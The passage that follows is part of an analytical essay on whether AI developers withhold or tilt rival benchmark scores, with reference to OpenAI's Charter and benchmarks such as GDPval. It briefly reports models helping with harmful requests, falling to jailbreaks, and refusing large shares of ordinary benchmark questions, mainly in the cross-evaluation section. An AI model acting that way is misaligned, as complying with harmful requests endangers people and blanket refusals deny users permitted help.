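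The second part of the paper models a situation closer to a launch post, because the firm decides whether to disclose the information after seeing it. If disclosure is free and everyone knows that the firm has the information, it discloses everything, as in the original unravelling argument. If disclosure has a cost, the firm discloses only news that is favourable enough to it. It also tends to disclose more when the two firms' products are close substitutes. Large AI models are close substitutes for many customers, so developers should be eager to publish comparisons they win.

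### What a commitment adds

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops when publishing a result causes the publisher a loss, even if everyone knows that the result exists. Smith gives the condition for the threshold below which a developer withholds. If margins are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold is twice the loss. A developer for which publishing causes a loss worth 5 points of margin therefore withholds results below 10. Readers assume that a silent developer's margin is 5, the average of the withheld results, and a published margin of 10 is also worth 5 after the loss.

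As Smith notes, critics of this model often ask why the cost should be the same whatever the news is. The cost of a commitment clearly depends on the news. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival costs it nothing if the rival does badly, but might cost it most of its business if the rival is about to build AGI. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's own cash flows. A rival's score can fit this definition when a developer's costly promise depends on it.

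For a developer that has found its rival ahead, the decision comes down to a simple comparison. Publication pays if

G > S + q × C.

G is what the developer gains in credibility by admitting the result, and S is what it loses in sales. C is what the commitment would cost if someone successfully invoked it, and q is how much publication raises the chance of that. G, S and C have to be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

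If C = 1,000 and S = 5, the expected cost of the commitment is 1,000q, which exceeds the lost sales only if q is greater than 0.005, or one in 200. If publication adds one chance in 1,000, the expected cost is 1, and the developer needs a gain in credibility of more than 6 to justify publishing. If it adds one chance in 50, the expected cost is 20, and the gain must exceed 25. Raising C to 10,000 lowers the threshold for q to 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

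So a commitment can matter a lot even if nobody thinks it is likely to be invoked, if invoking it would be ruinous. But q includes only the likelihood that publication adds. A developer that would keep its promise based on its private results can't avoid the consequences by hiding them, because it would act on them either way. Withholding helps a developer that would ignore the promise as long as nobody outside could tell.

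A more honest developer could still be tempted not to run the test. It might sincerely intend to assist any rival that came close to AGI, yet find reasons to put off measuring how close its rivals were. It would then have no result to hide and would not be breaking a promise. This seems the more worrying of the two temptations because it requires much less bad faith and leaves no record.

Anthropic has a different incentive because it has committed to delay if there is clear evidence that it is far ahead. A narrow lead could reduce its sales, but a very large one could require it to delay. Smith describes Wagenhofer's 1990 model, in which good news makes another party more likely to take an action that harms the firm, and the firm may disclose only moderate values. The model doesn't fit exactly, because Anthropic would apply its commitment itself. But if outsiders could use a published lead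 to press for a delay, Anthropic would also have a reason to prefer publishing moderate leads.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI should stop competing because it already met the condition for doing so in its own Charter. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the blogger argued that Altman's predictions had shortened to put AGI roughly two years away, and that OpenAI's flagship GPT models ranked behind Anthropic's and Google's on AI leaderboards. The Charter's example of a trigger also uses a two-year period.

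The argument has some force because it relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI can't easily dismiss the two-year estimate as far too optimistic, since its chief executive made it. Still, neither premise establishes what the clause requires.

Altman's prediction is about when AGI will arrive, while the clause is about a particular project's chance of building it. If Altman thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, no single rival's chance can be higher than 60%, but it could be much lower. A rival might have a 55% chance, since several developers could succeed in the same period, or a 20% chance if Altman thinks OpenAI is much more likely to succeed. If he based his prediction mainly on OpenAI's own progress, it suggests that OpenAI will also be close to AGI, so the rival may not have come close "before we do". A short timeline makes the condition easier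 to meet, but doesn't show that a rival has met it.

The leaderboard premise is weaker. Many popular leaderboards rank models by which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. A model can do well on such a test by being clear, friendly and well formatted in a short conversation. The Charter's definition of AGI, which OpenAI (2025) repeated in a letter to California's attorney general, is about autonomous work. A preference ranking doesn't compare models with human workers, and it usually doesn't require them to do a long job on their own.

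Rankings also don't show how small a lead is. On the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, a 50-point lead means that people are expected to prefer the leader's answer about 57% of the time. Some developer always ranks first, whether AGI is two years away or fifty, so a rival is only slightly more likely to rank first if it is about to build AGI than if it isn't. If it is 1.1 times as likely, an observer who gave the rival a 40% chance of building AGI within two years should raise that to about 42%. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) warns that leaderboards are often flawed and that the results companies publish lack transparency.

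A better ranking wouldn't fix all of this. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis still placed OpenAI's newest model second to one of Anthropic's on an index built from capability tests. That index is better evidence of what the models can do than a popularity contest, but it still compares only released models. The blogger's conclusion would require evidence that the leading rival was likely to soon produce systems that could replace people in most kinds of paid work.

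The argument also needs the rival to be value-aligned and safety-conscious. Plenty of people would say that of Anthropic or Google, and plenty wouldn't.

Finally, the clause has to bind OpenAI in some way. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, requires the company's commercial arm to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The memorandum doesn't mention the stop-and-assist clause, set a test for when it applies, or name anyone to judge that. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the memorandum as requiring OpenAI to adopt the Charter's principles, which goes a little further than the text. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still holds to stop-and-assist, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

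That request seems more reasonable than the demand that OpenAI surrender. The March argument doesn't show that the condition holds. But if Altman believes AGI is about two years away while rivals have models as good as his, OpenAI ought to be able to say what evidence would make the clause apply.

### Why one more score may not matter

The March argument also gives some indication of how large q is. Public rankings already placed OpenAI behind two rivals, and a critic had publicly connected those rankings to the clause. OpenAI still kept competing, releasing GPT-6 Astra in September and its successor in November. If those rankings didn't trigger the clause, one more benchmark score in an OpenAI system card probably wouldn't either.

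This is largely because the vague clause leaves so much to OpenAI's judgement. A developer with that much discretion doesn't need to hide scores to escape its promise. A precise trigger, such as a specific score on a named test, would be easier for outsiders to enforce, but it would also raise q, giving the developer a much stronger reason to withhold the result.

Outsiders can test released models themselves. If Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI publishes a rival's score on a benchmark, OpenAI can't keep the public from learning it by omitting it from its own results table. Withholding works better for results that outsiders can't easily reproduce. For example, a developer might have spent weeks building a harness that makes a rival's model much more capable than it looks in standard tests. The public would also learn the most about how close the rival was to AGI from this kind of result.

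A developer may gain by waiting even when outside scores are on the way. Smith mentions work by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) in which waiting has an option value for firms that expect a public announcement. Suppose a developer's model loses to a rival's by 10 points in the developer's own test, and the developer waits for an outside evaluator to report. If the evaluator finds a loss of 5 points, the developer has avoided publishing the worse number, and if the evaluator finds a loss of 20, the developer can still publish its own result.

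A company can also gain by disclosing unfavourable information. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that the standard models can't explain how often they do. One possible reason is that managers build a reputation for being forthcoming, which makes investors more likely to believe their good news. Smith also mentions fear of lawsuits over late disclosure. Bagnoli and Watts give the example of Progressive, an American insurer that showed some competitors' quotes beside its own on its website. A customer who sees Progressive show a rival's lower quote has some reason to trust it when it claims to be the cheapest.

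An AI developer could earn trust in the same way, and G might then be larger than S. But it gets much of this benefit by admitting small defeats. If it reports that a rival is two points ahead on a minor benchmark, it looks honest and does itself very little harm, and readers may assume that it would have reported a large defeat too. In Dye's model, however, a developer expected to be level with its rival publishes narrow losses and withholds heavy ones, so readers probably shouldn't assume this.

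### When a strong rival is convenient

Some commitments can instead tempt a developer to publish a rival's high score. A provision that OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. A high score for the rival on a dangerous task could then save OpenAI money by letting it release a model sooner or with cheaper safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had objected to the provision.

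In the model, the commitment term becomes a benefit. Suppose looser safeguards would be worth 200 to OpenAI, and publishing the rival's result adds a 5% chance that OpenAI can justify them. That added chance is worth 10, and publishing loses only 5 in sales, so OpenAI would gain from publishing even if nobody admired its honesty. If exaggerating the result would raise the chance to 15%, the exaggeration would be worth another 20, minus whatever OpenAI expected to lose from being exposed.

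OpenAI could make a rival's model look more dangerous than its own without inventing a number. It could put unusual effort into getting dangerous behaviour from the rival's model, or test the rival's safeguards with attacks it hadn't tried on its own model. Both are legitimate ways to look for risks. The results would mislead only if OpenAI compared them with results from a gentler test of its own model.

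There are some checks on this besides the provision's own conditions. OpenAI would have to claim that the rival's safeguards were worse than its own, and the rival would have every reason to dispute that. Bagnoli and Watts similarly expect little bias in disclosures about a rival, because the rival will eventually be able to check them. A rival AI developer can rerun the test on its own model almost immediately. But it might be slow to complain about an exaggerated capability score, because the score advertises its model for free.

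The provision may not last. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

Anthropic has a weaker version of the same incentive, since one impressive score by a rival might free it from its promise to delay.

A company in this position would like the rival to look weak in the company's launch post and strong in its safety documents. It could put little effort into eliciting the rival model's capabilities for the launch post and much more for the safety documents, and both scores would be accurate. Comparing the figures a developer gives its customers with those it uses to justify its safeguards can therefore help detect this kind of shaping.

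### Has anyone withheld a score because of a charter?

There doesn't appear to be public evidence that a developer has done this. The closest accounts describe other motives. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post that its author calls speculative in places, collects reports from current and former staff about safety work that AI companies keep internal. The possible motives it discusses include commercial advantage, reputation and future regulation, as well as innocent ones such as lack of time. It cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* article in which former Google DeepMind researchers said the company had grown cautious about papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Ordinary commercial interest is enough to explain that caution.

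Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review strongly criticizes OpenAI's record on its commitments and asks directly about stop-and-assist, but it doesn't accuse OpenAI of suppressing a rival's score.

This lack of evidence shouldn't reassure anyone much. Even if a withheld score came to light, outsiders would probably need an internal document or a witness to tell whether the developer withheld it to avoid an obligation under a charter or to protect its sales.

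Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* describes four ways companies can manage awkward information about risk, drawing on industries such as tobacco and pharmaceuticals. A developer could apply them to a rival's score by not running the test, keeping the result private, casting doubt on the benchmark, or declining to acknowledge what the result implies. The last would be by far the easiest for OpenAI, because it can let everyone see that a rival is ahead without discussing whether the Charter applies. Its 2026 principles, which leave out the stop-and-assist clause without withdrawing it, are consistent with that approach.

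## Do developers publish results in which a rival wins?

Developers fairly often publish results in which a rival wins. In September 2025, OpenAI published a new benchmark of professional work on which one of Anthropic's models beat every OpenAI model tested. Developers have published many other such results since, although in many cases the rival's score was already public.

### OpenAI's GDPval

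*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of how well AI models produce the reports, spreadsheets, slides and other work that professionals are paid for. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The 44 chosen occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

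OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public, five for each occupation, and used them to compare seven models from four companies. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people from the relevant occupation graded each attempt. The graders ranked unlabelled pieces of work, which let OpenAI calculate how often a model matched or beat a human expert. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour on average.

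Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 38.8% for GPT-5, its flagship at the time. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. Graders might have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes or Claude by its habit of writing in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself.

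The ranking depended on the file format. GPT-5 did better on plain text, and Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Graders rejected GPT-5's work mostly for formatting errors, and Claude's most often for not fully following the instructions. A buyer who wants correct calculations and one who wants a finished slide deck could reasonably draw different conclusions. The text tasks also tend to come from different occupations than the others, so the split may partly reflect the kind of work.

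OpenAI seems to have given Claude a fair chance. It ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface so that Claude could use a new feature for creating files, which probably helped it with the formats on which it won. OpenAI also found that prompting GPT-5 to check its work, including how its files looked, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points and removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. It reported that gain as a separate experiment and left Claude well ahead in the main results, although leading with the improved GPT-5 would have made Claude's lead look smaller.

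Among OpenAI's tests, GDPval is closest to the Charter's definition of AGI, because it compares models with paid professionals on work chosen for its economic value. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* described it as an early attempt to understand how close OpenAI's systems were to AGI. It is still some way from the definition. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and end after one attempt, so they don't test much autonomy, and the benchmark excludes manual labour and work that depends on communicating with other people. A model also gets credit for matching a professional, not only for outperforming one. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), GPT‑5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons but clearly won only 49.8%.

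The 2025 result is probably the best evidence against the idea that OpenAI hides rivals' scores because of its Charter. OpenAI ran the test itself, and outsiders would have struggled to pay for some 2,000 hours of expert grading per model, so it could have published only its own models' scores with little risk that anyone would discover the omission. But the result hardly tested the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. Professionals still beat Claude more than half the time on self-contained computer tasks, so nobody could have used the result to show that Anthropic was close to AGI. OpenAI lost some prestige and perhaps some sales by publishing it, but that is weak evidence of what it would do with a score that did suggest a rival was close to AGI.

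### Did rivals stay in GDPval?

OpenAI reported GDPval results in several later launch posts but didn't always include rival models. In July 2026 it switched from its own human-graded version to GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis that rates models on an Elo scale.

| Date | OpenAI's model | Best rival published |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5: 38.8% | Claude Opus 4.1: 47.6% |
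| December 2025 | GPT-5.2: 70.9% | none in the launch post |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4: 83.0% | none |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5: 84.9% | Claude Opus 4.7: 80.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,747.8 (GDPval-AA) | Claude Fable 5: 1,759.6 (GDPval-AA) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: none | none |

OpenAI doesn't seem to have left rivals' scores out of its December and March posts to hide a defeat. Both posts compared the new model only with OpenAI's own older ones, on every benchmark. At a briefing in December, OpenAI also gave reporters some rivals' scores. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, a news report on that briefing, compares GPT-5.2's 70.9% on GDPval with 53.3%, presumably Gemini 3 Pro's score. In March OpenAI would probably have won a comparison, since GPT-5.4's 83.0% was higher than the score Claude Opus 4.7 got a month later.

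OpenAI kept rivals in its published comparisons in July, when it was behind, although the timing of their return in April, when it was ahead, looks convenient. Its defeat in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) was narrow, because a gap of 11.8 points on the usual Elo scale means that the leader should win about 52% of comparisons.

Neither version appeared in the announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September. The newsletter Tech Trenches noticed this and reported that GDPval was missing from the system card too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Tech Trenches argued that the company had left out its test that came closest to grading a job, just when it was making a claim about jobs. When asked about AGI, Brockman replied that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". That was true of the Microsoft contract, but the Charter's stop-and-assist clause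 is a separate promise.

The announcement doesn't explain why the benchmark is missing, but there are several possible innocent reasons. OpenAI had already stopped reporting the human-graded version in July, before the AGI claim, which Tech Trenches doesn't mention. The test is also expensive, especially if OpenAI has to pay for grading rivals' work too. It had also become less useful, because once the best models match or beat experts about 85% of the time, comparing them with experts does little to distinguish them from each other. Patwardhan and colleagues had expected this and suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models.

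OpenAI may also have reported GDPval results indirectly, through Astra's score on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The index includes GDPval-AA as one of its ten parts.

OpenAI published a score of 61.2 for Astra on the whole index, behind three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7. It therefore probably didn't leave out a separate GDPval-AA row to hide that Claude was ahead, though that row might have shown another defeat, because Anthropic had won in July and had since released a newer model. If OpenAI had a selfish motive, it more likely concerned its own claim, since a modest score for economically valuable work would have given readers a reason to measure Astra against the Charter. The switch in July makes an innocent explanation more likely.

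### Defeats in the launch tables

OpenAI's launch posts contain plenty of other defeats, but a reader may have to scroll down to find them. The post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), has a summary table near the top and fuller tables at the bottom. Eight rows of the summary include a rival's score, and GPT-5.5 leads in seven of them. The tables at the bottom add 16 more rows with a rival's score, and GPT-5.5 loses ten of those. (The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro wins one of the ten.)

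One of the ten is SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems on which GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%. In the main text, OpenAI reported the 58.6% and said the model solved more tasks than previous ones, without mentioning Claude. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% on the same benchmark, against 80% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI again gave the comparison only in the tables, and opened its discussion of coding with an index on which Sol was ahead.

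The Astra announcement follows the same pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and two other Claude models. OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but at least one Claude model beats it by 0.2 to 1.1 points in three of the six rows of OpenAI's coding table. Publishing these figures is much better than omitting them, because careful readers can use them to correct the marketing, but people who read only the text get a more favorable picture of Astra.

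Most of these admissions took little courage, because Anthropic had already published its own SWE-Bench Pro score and Artificial Analysis publishes its index. A defeat is better evidence of candour when the losing developer ran the rival's model itself. In July OpenAI reported 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. OpenAI said in September that it had evaluated the Claude models independently, so it could probably have withheld this result, although a loss of 0.4 points did it very little harm.

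Other large developers have also published results in which a rival wins. Google DeepMind's own table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, well below GPT-5.3-Codex's score in OpenAI's harness. Anthropic's launch table for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 showed Gemini 3 Pro ahead on GPQA Diamond. Meta's table for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed a DeepSeek model slightly ahead on one general knowledge test and one coding test. xAI's table for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 showed GPT-5 ahead on several tests, but xAI was selling that model largely on its low price, so lower scores mattered less.

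According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 in every row of Anthropic's June 2026 comparison, and Anthropic's figures for GPT-5.5 matched OpenAI's own where both companies reported the same tests. Fable 5 must have won largely because it was the stronger model. Artificial Analysis also ranked it higher, at 59.9 against 54.8 in the version of the index that OpenAI cited in July.

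Still, even a much better model usually loses at least one of many comparisons. If it has a 90% chance of winning each of ten independent comparisons, it has only a 35% chance of winning all ten. OpenAI's July tables have GPT-5.5 ahead of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, by 93.6% to 92.6%, so Fable 5 would not have led every comparison in Anthropic's table if Anthropic had included that familiar benchmark. So many models now score above 90% on GPQA that it hardly separates them, which is a decent reason to leave it out, but a reader can't tell from the table whether that was Anthropic's reason.

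### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards so that the other could test them properly. Both published their findings on 27 August.

Each company reported results that favoured the other. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when a user's requests conflicted with them. They gave fewer false answers to factual questions, partly because they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. They did worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic found o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more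 willing than Claude to help with harmful requests.

These were mainly tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. They are much weaker evidence of whether companies will publish a rival's superior capabilities. A company can admit that a competitor's model is better behaved without admitting that customers would get more work out of it. Good behaviour doesn't bring a rival closer to AGI, so these findings couldn't have met the main condition of the stop-and-assist clause, though they might help show that the rival was safety-conscious. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, which gave both a reason to be fair.

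There doesn't appear to have been a second joint round. OpenAI has since published tests of Claude's behaviour that it ran alone. In the Astra announcement, it reported results from an internal benchmark of how safely models operate a computer, on which lower scores are better. Astra scored 2.4%, and the three Claude models scored between 9.5% and 18.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, scored 22.0%.

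OpenAI published a result in which its July model did worse than all three Claude models, but it did so while launching a replacement that beat them. The July launch post didn't include this comparison. The benchmark may not have existed then, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI held anything back. It does suggest that a developer can easily look candid by admitting a defeat once a better model is on sale, when the admission does much less harm.

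### Evidence from many releases

Critics can cherry-pick launch posts to show that developers cherry-pick benchmarks, so it helps to look at many releases together. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% (about 146) were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

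This fragmentation limits comparisons between companies. It also explains many of the blanks in launch tables, since developers mostly copy the scores their rivals have published.

But Baack and colleagues counted which benchmarks developers mentioned in announcements, so the figure of 63.2% doesn't measure how often developers hide defeats. A developer can include its rivals in a benchmark that nobody else uses. The study also covered models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests from a chatbot. It left out system cards, where developers often report more results.

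Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress, which seems a fair description of how companies choose their tests. Industry also writes more of those tests than it used to. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, 52.3% had industry affiliations, rising to 64.5% for benchmarks published in 2025. A developer that writes its own benchmark can define success to suit its models, though it can still lose, as happened with GDPval.

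Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for strategic reporting more directly. Their method estimates the score a model should get on a benchmark, given how it and other models did elsewhere:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the expected score between 0 and 100%. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty and about 73% when α × (C − D) is 1.

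Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. If developers publish results where a model does unusually well for its general ability and omit those where it does unusually badly, their published scores should tend to be higher than the formula predicts. They found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors, so a developer had some stake in the answer, but the code is public.

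The null result counts against the crudest suspicion, that developers routinely publish only the benchmarks on which their models do far better than their general ability would suggest. A bias that large and common would probably have shown up. A smaller one could easily escape. Suppose a researcher compares 25 self-reported scores with 25 independent ones, that scores typically miss their predictions by about 10 points, and that selective reporting raises the self-reported average by 3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

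√(10²/25 + 10²/25) ≈ 2.8 points,

and a standard significance test would miss the bias about four times out of five. These numbers are invented, but a bias of 3 points would be enough to change the winner in many rows of a launch table.

The method can also miss some of the bias it is meant to detect, because it estimates C from the scores in the dataset. If a developer publishes only flattering scores, the estimate of its model's capability rises and those scores no longer look unusual. Part of the data comes from Epoch AI's own tests under consistent conditions, which limits this problem for the models Epoch tested. A surprisingly high score can also have an honest cause, such as specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates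 on coding.

A more basic limit for studying rival evaluations is that the dataset records a model's benchmark score regardless of which company put it in a launch table. The dataset could still be complete if OpenAI left Claude's score out of a post but Anthropic published it. It also would not include the result of a private test that OpenAI ran on Claude and never released.

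## How can a comparison be tilted without a false number?

A developer that publishes some results in which its model loses can still make the model look better than it is. Whoever runs a comparison decides which benchmarks to include, which version of the rival's model to test, how long each model may think, which tools and harness it gets, how many attempts it has, how to count refusals, and which run to report. Any of these decisions can change which model wins, without anyone inventing a number.

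### Which benchmarks

Suppose two models are equally good, so that each benchmark is a coin toss, and a developer runs both on 20 benchmarks. Its own model will win at least eight of them with a probability of

1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + … + 77,520) ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The numbers in brackets count the ways of winning each number of benchmarks from zero to seven out of the 20. A developer that publishes only eight wins can therefore usually fill its table even if the models are equal. If it had named eight benchmarks in advance, its model would have had a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight, but the two tables would look identical.

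A weaker model with a 40% chance of winning each benchmark still gets at least eight wins about 58% of the time. In practice the benchmarks aren't independent, since a model that wins one coding test will probably win the next. That makes lopsided wins and losses more common and lowers the 0.87 figure, towards 0.5 if all the benchmarks measure the same thing.

A developer can also leave out only some of its losses. If it has ten wins and ten losses and omits five of the losses, its table shows ten wins and five losses, which looks candid.

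A reader can look for benchmarks that the developer used last time and has since dropped, then check whether anyone else has run them. For example, GDPval was missing from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own adaptation and found Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means graders should prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each. Artificial Analysis published this a few days after the launch, and OpenAI had innocent reasons for dropping the test, but a GDPval row would probably have made Astra look bad.

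Developers can also have an advantage on a benchmark because they have seen the questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) criticises OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch AI, and for agreeing with Epoch not to disclose the funding until OpenAI's o3 model was released. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, the hardest part. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, although with so few problems this doesn't prove much.

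### Which version, how much thinking and which tools

OpenAI's table for Astra shows how much the choice of rival version can matter. On Terminal-Bench Science, OpenAI listed 64.6% for Astra, 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 21.4% for the older Claude Fable 5. Astra leads the newer Claude by 12 points and the older one by 43. In several other rows, OpenAI had a score only for Fable 5, which is understandable because Fable 5.1 was two days old. A reader can catch this kind of tilt by checking whether each score is for the newest model the rival had released when the table was published.

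A tilted comparison is harder to notice when two versions of a model share a name. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the scores it reported for Anthropic's Fable on two tests came from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. This probably helped Anthropic, since Fable, the public version, might have refused some of the tasks.

Most large models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before they answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six settings on a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning. A reader therefore can't correct for a difference in effort between two models by assuming that more thinking always helps.

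OpenAI's stated rule is to report the maximum score at any effort setting. This is fair if every model gets the same number of tries, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If six settings were equally good, and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the best of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average. A developer that tests its own model at six settings and copies one score for the rival gets that advantage. Readers can check for the effort setting beside both scores, and for the cost of each run if the tester gives it.

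Tools such as web search or code execution can matter as much as effort. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the puzzle benchmark, also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs. In one maze game, Astra wrote a maze solver, then a program for combat, and then one to predict where the patrols would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the humans who set the benchmark's baseline could not run code. Its policy is to test without tools unless the published settings state otherwise. The label "with tools" in a launch table helps, but two models with that label may have different search engines or different time limits on tool use.

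### How many attempts

OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra therefore leads by about 32 points with one attempt each and about 31 with four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would have increased the lead to 43 points. OpenAI didn't do this, and it labelled both figures.

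There is no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would have solved

1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 96%

of them within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it rarely or never solves. Extra attempts help most when a model succeeds on many tasks some of the time, and a reader can't tell that from a single score.

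Limits on time and turns can tilt a comparison in a similar way. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own two models. It said in a footnote that this had little effect because the models are fast. That may well be true, but the footnote doesn't mention a similar change for the Claude models in the same row.

### How to count a refusal

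When a model declines a question, the tester can count it as a failure, pass the question to another model, or leave it out. The choice matters for Anthropic's recent models. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's classifiers screened prompts about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI engineering before they reached Fable 5. A tester could have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer those prompts instead.

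The evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second best on Vals AI's ranking. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which put the model in 94th place. The effect is smaller where the classifiers intervene less. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the newer model's score on a command-line test of 267 tasks fell from 85.02% to 79.03% when Vals AI counted the 23 tasks that involved a fallback as failures. The drop implies that the fallback had helped to solve 16 of the 23.

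OpenAI used a fallback when it tested Fable 5.1 on a medical benchmark. It left both Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. It disclosed both choices, and both seem reasonable, since near-zero scores caused by refusals would have been much more misleading than blanks.

The best method depends on the question. A biologist choosing a product should care about refusals, because she can't use them. OpenAI's Charter, however, would require judging whether a rival is close to AGI, and a refusal is almost no evidence about what the rival's model can do. Counting a refusal as a failure makes the rival look less capable than it is, and counting the fallback's answer measures a different model. Readers can look for the word "fallback" and for the number of tasks behind each score.

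### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, provides the clearest example of how a harness can affect results. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
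| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two harnesses differ mostly in how they handle memory. In the standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features that its developer built. Astra could keep its private reasoning between requests and compress a long history into a summary instead of losing the oldest part. With these features and no reasoning effort, it beat its best score in the standard harness by 34 points.

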